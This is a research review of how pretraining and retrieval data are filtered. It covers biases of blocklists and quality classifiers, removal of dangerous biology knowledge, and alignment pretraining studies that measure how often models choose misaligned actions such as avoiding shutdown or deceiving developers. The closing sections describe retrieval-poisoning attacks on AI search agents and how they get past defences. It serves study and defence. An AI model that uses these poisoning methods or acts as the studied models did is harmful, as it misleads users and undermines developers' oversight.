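A blocklist filter drops a whole page if any word on it matches a list of banned words. The makers of C4, a dataset built from the April 2019 crawl, used a list originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because long pages have more chances to contain a banned word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of 400 words has about a 4% chance of removal, and a page of 4,000 words about 33%.

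Only 31% of the removed documents were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

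The best-known result is about dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier built from tweets and census data to guess which variety of English each document was in. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned.

But those labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to it. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labelled with the least confidence, and in only 23% of those labelled with the most. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The blocklist did reduce the frequency of every dialect feature the team looked for, so the disparity is probably real, but 42% is a poor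 estimate of its size.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. Two linguistics students read a sample that deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and they would have kept 88.5% of the sentences in it that the filters had flagged. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

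### Language identification

A language identifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and the curator chooses a cut-off. C4 kept only pages that scored at least 99%, while other projects have accepted 50% or 65%.

Filters make more mistakes on pages from some parts of the world than others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to work out each site's topic, who ran it and where. The team then ran ten language and quality filters on another page from each site. When they removed the pages with the lowest English scores, one language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as a page linked to northern Europe. This was partly because East Asian sites more often belonged to manufacturers, whose pages scored badly in every region, but Asian pages still scored lower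 after the team accounted for topic and length.

The team found two further causes. Language identifiers sometimes mistake English text for another language when it contains many names of products, people or places. Other pages are bilingual, and scoring the whole page at once can cause a filter to remove the English text along with the rest. All the pages in the study had already passed a loose check for English, so the gap on the raw web may be larger.

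### Rules on length and repetition

Rule-based filters use simple counts to screen pages. A widely copied set of rules, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, limits the length of a page and its words, repeated lines and phrases, and symbols. It also requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with".

In effect, these rules select continuous prose. Lucy and colleagues found that the rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 40% from online shops, but only 19% from law firms and other legal sites. They removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Fashion and shopping pages often consist of product names and specifications that make sense only beside a photograph. Removal rates differed little by region, from 26% in northern Europe to 31% in East Asia. The rules removed slightly more of organisations' pages than individuals',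 although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing.

A filtering rule used alone may not help much. Mohri and colleagues trained models on differently filtered versions of the same sample. At every computing budget, at least two versions gave better results than the one filtered only by the repetition rule.

### Removal of copies

Programs usually find exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each text, and near-copies by checking how many short runs of words two texts share. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, removing exact copies alone cut two thirds of the documents that passed the earlier rules.

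Deduplication removes little unique text. It mainly removes information about how common each text is, since a licence notice found on a million sites and a diary entry found on one both end up as a single copy. The curator, rather than the web, then decides what to repeat. Curators often do add repetition back, as the Olmo 3 team did by including its top-rated pages seven times. This can work well. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German-language models trained several times over a small, strictly filtered set did better than models trained once on a larger, less strictly filtered one.

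The effect of this step alone on a model is less clear. Lucy and colleagues didn't test it, and Mohri and colleagues' samples were probably too small to contain many copies.

### Classifiers trained to recognise "good" text

A quality classifier learns to tell a small reference set, which the curator considers good, from a random sample of the web. It then scores every page. Let p_good(x) and p_web(x) stand for how likely a page *x* is to occur in each collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier gives the score

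s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

The ranking therefore depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A page scores well if it is much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if it is not typical of the reference set.

Suppose the reference set is 30% tutorials and 70% conversation, while the web is 1% tutorials, 35% conversation and 64% advertisements. The ratios of reference share to web share are 30 for tutorials, 2 for conversation and 0 for advertisements, which give scores of 0.97, 0.67 and 0. A curator who keeps the top-scoring 1% of the web gets only tutorials, although most of the reference set is conversation.

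Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in models with 350 million parameters. As they filtered more strictly, scores on school science questions mostly rose, but with most reference sets the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference texts. In another test, they built a "good" set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on web pages picked by a classifier that had learned to recognise the set reached 53.8%. They conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that resemblance to good text matters less than curators assume.

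Which pages a quality classifier rates as good depends heavily on its reference set. Lucy and colleagues tested a classifier whose good examples were pages that Reddit users had linked to. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages kept 43% of game developers' pages, while dropping only the bottom tenth removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. Classifiers that used Wikipedia for their good examples gave high scores to pages about research, film and music.

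*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed audit of this kind. It rebuilt the filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much bigger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

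The filter also gave news outlets that fact-checkers rated as unreliable about the same scores as reliable ones, so filters of this kind offer almost no protection against well-written falsehoods.

Newer classifiers often learn from a language model's ratings instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value and a small model learned to predict the ratings, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025). Deas and colleagues found that 0.03% of documents in FineWeb were labelled as African American Language, compared with 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. The figure was 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline and 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The labels are as unreliable here as in C4, and these datasets also differ in their sources. But when the team tested 16 filters directly,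 most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language.

Keeping more African American Language text wouldn't necessarily represent its speakers well. Annotators considered more than a quarter of such texts in C4 unsuitable for a model to imitate, though they often disagreed about which ones.

### The gains from quality filtering

The case for filtering is that it gives a better model for the same money. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so one pass over the 2.1% of text that DCLM's pipeline keeps takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed for a pass over all the text. The FineWeb team gained 11 points on school science questions by changing only the data.

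Other languages show similar benefits. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two quality classifiers on models with about a billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens. Both classifiers gave better results than rules and removing duplicates alone, and the stricter one, which kept 137 billion words instead of 171 billion, gave the best accuracy. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that switching a partly trained model to filtered text helped about as much as using filtered text from the start. It also found that a classifier built on DCLM's reference texts improved French scores, while one built on FineWeb-Edu's ratings made no difference.

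A filter can raise a model's scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares two selection methods with random selection from DCLM's data, using models with 1.34 billion parameters. "Targeted" tests are those on which the selection methods were meant to raise scores.

| Selection | Targeted tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.2 | 45.8 |
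| UCE-filter | 64.5 | 46.8 |
| DSIR | 61.7 | 41.8 |

DSIR raised the model's score by half a point on its target tasks but lowered it by four points on other tasks. UCE-filter improved both scores, so filtering doesn't have to narrow what a model does well. However, a curator who checked only the target tasks would have rated both methods as improvements.

Some of the measured gain may also come from leaked test questions. Benchmark questions appear on the web, and they resemble the educational text that classifiers score highly. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed benchmark questions into ordinary documents and scored them all. DCLM's classifier put every question from two popular benchmarks in the top 5%. Strict filtering therefore raises the share of leaked questions in the training data. The experiment didn't measure how much this inflates benchmark scores.

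### Training without any filter

Mohri and colleagues make the strongest argument against quality filtering, that it stops being useful once a developer has enough computing power. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, repeating the data many times, and measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner datasets. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but with much more of it, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters.

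The strictest filter was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it left only about 14 million tokens of a 670-million-token sample. But looser filters that kept up to half the text also did worse. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the team had randomly shuffled, perhaps because such pages still show which words tend to appear together.

A simplified model suggests why size matters. Suppose a linear model has room for *r* patterns, and the data contain more, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … that reflect how common and how pronounced they are. If the inputs for different patterns never overlap, the lowest error the model can reach is

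σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise

Suppose a dataset contains junk with strength 3 and two useful subjects with strengths 2 and 1. A model that can learn only two patterns learns the junk and the first subject, and misses the second. Filtering out the junk would let it learn both subjects. A model that can learn three patterns learns both subjects even with the junk present, so filtering doesn't help it.

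The team estimates that, for all of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would start to outperform text filtered by RefinedWeb's method at about 10³⁰ training operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and the estimate extrapolates from samples thousands of times smaller than the full crawl. Filtering will probably remain worthwhile for most developers for years.

The argument also depends on little of the junk being convincingly false. The team expects a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it trains on enough pages with that error. To see how common such pages are, they searched for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. An attacker would try to reverse that ratio on a subject with few pages,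 and a bigger model would be no defence. Quality filters also offer little protection, because a planted comment rarely changes a page's score.

### Matching images to captions

Web pages often attach a short description to an image, and many of these descriptions are useless. To find the good ones, the makers of LAION-5B and similar datasets used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers. If *u* is the list for an image and *v* the list for its caption, the filter keeps the pair when

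(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

exceeds a threshold, 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp, a public benchmark for data selection, set the threshold so that the top 30% of pairs passed. Its makers chose this filter because it led to better image classification.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran DataComp's CLIP-based filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs in *Who's in and who's out?*. About 48% of English captions passed, a higher share than in any other language, unsurprisingly, since CLIP learned from English captions. Pairs from stock photo sites passed far more often than average. Pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity terms.

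Small differences in pass rates can widen an existing imbalance. Before filtering, a commercial face-recognition service labelled 42% more single-face images as male than as female. The pass rate for male faces was only 3.8 percentage points higher, but this widened the gap to 64%. Filtering didn't always disadvantage under-represented groups, though. Faces labelled as Black passed most often, followed by white and then Asian faces. All these labels are guesses by software, and some of the differences may reflect how carefully particular websites write captions rather than how CLIP treats the people shown.

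### Whether the models are worse for these groups

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on language filtering with image models. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP-style models on image-caption pairs in English only, on pairs in all languages, and on the same multilingual pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models of each kind, each on the same number of pairs (10 billion). The table shows average accuracy.

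| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet (mostly Western pictures) | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only models sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower. They recognised 29.9% of household objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated multilingual data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. The filter therefore made models worse for poorer households, but most of the gap remained without it. Much of the improvement came from translation, since removing the filter without translating hardly changed the result for household objects.

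A curator who judged the data by ImageNet would have chosen the English filter. But Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on global data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only models on the Western tests and still do better on the others.

For text, the evidence is much weaker. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on C4 would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any to test this. The audits of school newspapers and "about" pages also examined only the data. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which filtering on identity terms made a model worse for the community concerned. Models often handle minority dialects badly, but this could happen without any filter, because the web contains so little text in those dialects. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without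 the blocklist, so a direct test would only require training the same model on each version and comparing the two on text written by the people affected.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Filtering too little can do more serious harm than filtering too much. In 2023 David Thiel found that LAION-5B linked to thousands of images of child sexual abuse, partly by comparing image fingerprints with those of known material. The dataset went offline that December. Hong and colleagues note that LAION's classifier for sexual content had failed to tag some of the images.

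The CLIP filter could not have been expected to catch illegal images, because it measures whether a caption fits its image, and an accurately captioned one passes. A few thousand entries among five billion is roughly one in a million, far too few for spot checks to find or for benchmark scores to reflect. Matching images against lists of known fingerprints works at that scale, but it misses any image that nobody has reported yet.

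The cleaned reissue, Re-LAION-5B, omits the links that LAION removed, but it does not affect copies of the old list, images already downloaded from it or models already trained on those images. Deleting a link also leaves the picture online until the host removes it.

Other datasets may have the same problem. DataComp's makers removed pairs that their classifiers flagged as sexual. From a sample, Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of the 12.8 billion remaining pairs came from sites that an internet security company classifies as containing pornography, violence or extremism. Around 33 million of those would also pass the CLIP filter. Hong's team did not look at the images, so it is unknown whether any are illegal.

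## Filtering or adding content to change behaviour

Some curators remove or add text to change what a model knows or how it acts, regardless of the effect on its benchmark scores. In the best tests of whether this works, researchers train several models from scratch and vary only the text being removed or added. These tests suggest that removing facts effectively keeps a model ignorant of them, but that removing toxic text can make a model harder to correct later.

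### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain these models and developers can't recall the copies.

Their filter had two stages. The first kept any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier then checked the rest. More than 90% of documents passed the first stage, so the filtering added less than 1% to training computation. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

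The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, then tested them on questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no clear loss.

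The main alternative was circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It worked about as well as filtering until someone retrained the model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models. When the team retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted.

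That is still a modest barrier, because the retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good text than to pay for the computation. The collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using the missing facts when someone supplies them. When the team gave the filtered models a paper's abstract, the models answered questions about it well, as the unfiltered model did. An assistant that can search the web could therefore regain much of the knowledge that filtering removed. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this gap by giving only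 vetted users a database of the removed material.

The team also tried a form of poisoning on its own models by training them on papers rewritten to contain false biology. This didn't clearly work better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

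A filter that drops whole documents also removes harmless passages, and it misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless test subject. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though the largest was still small by current standards.

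### Text about how AI systems behave

A lot of the text about AI on the web describes systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model told that it is an AI assistant picks up such behaviour from its training data. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of documents written by language models, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

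The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Questions used to write the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
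| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, with nearly 3,000 documents for each question, so the 9% could partly reflect training on similar situations. The second set had no matching documents, and the good examples worked just as well there. Bad examples made no difference on the second set, and on the first they only brought the model to the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence that good examples improve behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bad ones worsen it.

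The effect persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one.

Tice and colleagues describe the loss in other abilities as minor, since the average over seven tests fell by only two to four percentage points. But when the good examples were included throughout pretraining, scores on school science and on physical common sense each fell by 11 points. The team trained each variant only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance. The models were also too weak for realistic tasks, so the results show which of two options a model picks, not what it would do as an agent. The good examples also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment.

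An outsider would struggle to copy this method because the added documents contained about 5.5 billion tokens, 13,000 times as many as the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. But the result for the filtered model suggests that people who write about AI online already influence how models behave, without intending to.

### Rewriting harmful text

Dropping a harmful page also discards any true and useful information it contains. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used language models to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and then rewrote many of them. They turned pages that scored 1 to 3 into explanations with added context. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues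 into articles on the ethics involved. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently capable general model can rewrite toxic text without special training for the task.

Maini and colleagues also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. As the trained model generates text, a search program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

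The researchers compared models with 1.7 billion parameters, all of which rarely complied with harmful requests after ordinary safety fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which often weakens the effects of safety training, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
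| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added as well | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest pages produced a slightly worse model than using no filter, while every kind of rewritten text helped. The tags worked only if they were introduced early in training. When the team introduced them in fine-tuning instead, the model complied about 30% of the time.

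However, these models were not hard to retrain deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions of a filtered model from this project and found that these versions didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

### When toxic text helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data of models with a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until it made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including adding a steering vector that pushed them away from toxicity as they generated text. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, as rated by an automatic tool.

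| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every correction. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's, so the last row overstates its advantage. But with weak steering, it was still less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and lost less language ability. Adding toxic text beyond about 10% made the steered models worse again.

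Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It represents each as a direction in its internal space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. Let *v* be the direction for toxicity and *w* the direction for some other concept, both of length 1. Moving the model's activity by α along *v* also changes the other concept by

α(v · w)

Suppose v and w are unit vectors for a model's toxicity direction and its direction for another concept. If v · w is 0.8, a shift of 10 away from toxicity also shifts the other concept by 8, and if it is 0.4, by only 4. A model that has seen little toxic text is less likely to represent toxicity in a separate direction, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs other concepts more.

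Some overlap is unavoidable. With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

This is 0.43 for the researchers' toy network, which has 12 patterns in four dimensions. When they added examples of a rare pattern, its overlap with the others fell, as the explanation predicts.

Models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently curated data. Removing more toxic text made the models write less of it but also made them worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning every model on examples of each task before testing it did not close the gap. The models best at identifying toxicity were trained on data from which the least toxic pages had been removed. Such models would be useful for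 content moderation but perhaps not for a chatbot.

Toxicity filters also hurt unrelated abilities. The strictest one removed 39% of the text and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of training text could explain the drop, but a reverse filter that removed the least toxic 8% of the text raised the scores by 1.7%. Toxic text is not always badly written. In one of their datasets, books contained the most profanity and sexual content, and removing them lowered question-answering scores.

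### When removal beats correction

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime. A specific scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has never read it can't easily work it out. Tendencies don't depend on such facts, and a model can pick them up from ordinary text, so it may need examples of what to avoid.

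The experiments mostly fit this distinction, but "tendencies" is too broad. Removing text about AI made models choose the unaligned option less often, and keeping 4chan out of the data made models less toxic if they weren't corrected afterwards. However, the models trained on clean data didn't benefit fully from correction. Filtering toxic text may suit a developer who plans no further training, but almost every chatbot goes through further training.

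A model that knows little about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more reluctant on other subjects. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

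Rathi and Radford think the first model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because insults use many words that also appear in harmless text. In medicine, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other would need to train it on both.

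### When in training to intervene

Adding text late takes much less compute, because the developer can start from an existing model. Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, mixed half and half with ordinary text. This model was trained on about a tenth as many good examples as one given them throughout. After fine-tuning and preference training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls such late training on documents "alignment midtraining" and describes the half-and-half mixture as standard practice.

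The effect of adding less content may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect of the good examples in the other study lasted through more than two million fine-tuning conversations, perhaps because those examples contained about a hundred times as many tokens.

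Introducing safety data at the start of pretraining isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from Safety Pretraining at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until then, each model trained only on pages rated safe.

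With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before fine-tuning, and the one that read only safe pages was the least safe. With the search program that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Models that started earlier also read more of the rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount, but Sam and colleagues note that more of this text didn't consistently make models safer. Because the best starting point depends on how the finished model will generate text, it makes sense to decide that first.

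### Who decides and who finds out

The developer chooses what to remove or add, but often leaves the individual judgements to another company's software. A Llama model compiled the blocklist for dangerous biology, and an OpenAI model supplied the harm scores used in rewriting the web pages. The toxicity filters used a tool trained on people's ratings of online comments, so they reflected those people's ideas of what is offensive. Tice and colleagues say that choosing the right values is beyond the scope of their work, and that someone with bad values could use the same methods.

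The animal study shows how this might look in practice. Its documents describe concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions take for granted and that leads to better results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. They used the documents openly on their own model, but it would be data poisoning if an outsider slipped the same documents into another developer's dataset.

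Users usually can't find out which choices a developer made. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said exactly what or how much they removed, how they did it or how they checked the result. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known language models in 2023, and only two had fully public training data. Developers who did describe their filters rarely explained why they had chosen them.

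Publishing everything could also do harm, because a collection of the removed pages on dangerous biology would be useful to the people the filter is meant to stop. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not those pages. Maini and colleagues propose a compromise, a report card for each dataset that shows how its pages score for harm and how often phrases from 14 harmful categories occur. Users could then compare datasets without reading their worst pages. But the card wouldn't reveal that a developer had added millions of documents about well-behaved AI systems, or about anything else that counts as harmless.

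## Poisoned documents that a model reads when it answers

An attacker can change an assistant's answers by planting a document for it to retrieve, without altering its training data. The document can take effect as soon as the assistant's search can find it.

The attack works only if the search finds the planted text and the model then repeats or obeys it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(found) × P(followed, if found)

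If a search returns a planted page for 30% of the questions the attacker cares about, and the model repeats the page's claim in 20% of those cases, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. Many tests measure only the second probability, because the researchers put the planted page into the search results themselves. In real use, the success rate would be lower in proportion to how often the search misses the page.

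### The first systematic study

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. The search program turned the question and every text in a database into lists of numbers, then gave the model the five texts whose numbers best matched the question's. For each target question, the team chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to the database. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time with a database of 2.7 million texts, 99% with 5.2 million and 91% with 8.8 million.

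Each planted text began with a copy of the question, which made the text easy for the search program to find. The rest was a short false passage written by GPT-4. The attacker didn't need access to the search program or the model. The table shows the results of planting other kinds of text in the smallest database.

| Planted text | Planted share of the texts found | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
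| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters chosen to match the search | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimised only to control the model | 0% | 2% |

A large database gave no protection. The attack still worked at least 94% of the time against a chatbot the team built on 21 million Wikipedia passages, because a planted passage competes only with true passages on the same subject. The attack worked less often when the system retrieved more than five texts, since the extra ones were clean.

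The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the exact question and could supply all five documents the model read. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate only to 79–93%. Against an agent that chose its own searches, the attack worked 52% to 72% of the time.

### Results on newer systems

Many search systems now cut documents into short pieces and use a second model to re-rank the pieces that the first search finds. When Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%. Cutting a planted text can separate the part that matches the question from the part that misleads the model. But when the team wrote texts in which each piece worked on its own, the success rate rose to 92%.

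The cutting may matter more than the re-ranking. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested re-ranking as one of seven separate defences, and PoisonedRAG still worked 61% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini. A re-ranker also favours a text that contains the user's question. A simple check for copied questions lowered the rate to 9%.

Jung and colleagues then designed an attack that passes this check. The attack leaves out the question, mixes false passages with ordinary ones, and changes some words so that the planted documents don't resemble one another. With ten documents per question, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over the seven defences. Those figures come from the question set where the attack worked best. On a set of web search questions, where the team tested only open models, the average success rate was about 25%.

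Attacks through the open web are harder because the planted pages must compete with everyone else's. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations about health, money, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service, so P(found) was fixed at 1. Overall success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%.

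| Planted material | Average success | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False statement hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages, with later ones citing earlier ones | 37.2% | 75.0% |

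The attack succeeded more often as the number of apparently different sources increased. Repeating one source didn't help the attacker, and neither did ranking higher in the results.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the attacker's answer in 12.5% of these cases, far less often than in the tests by Jung and colleagues. The questions differ, but a likely reason is that planted text made up a smaller share of the retrieved text. Ten planted documents can displace the true ones from a small set of retrieved texts. Here, at least seven of the ten results were genuine, and the model could search again.

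A single false page can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on a subject its training didn't cover. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built a miniature web of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, then placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available and the model could make as many searches as it needed, but it rarely searched much further and still gave its wrong answers confidently. GPT-5 is an older model, so current ones may do better. But they can't rely on their training either when people ask about new companies or breaking news.

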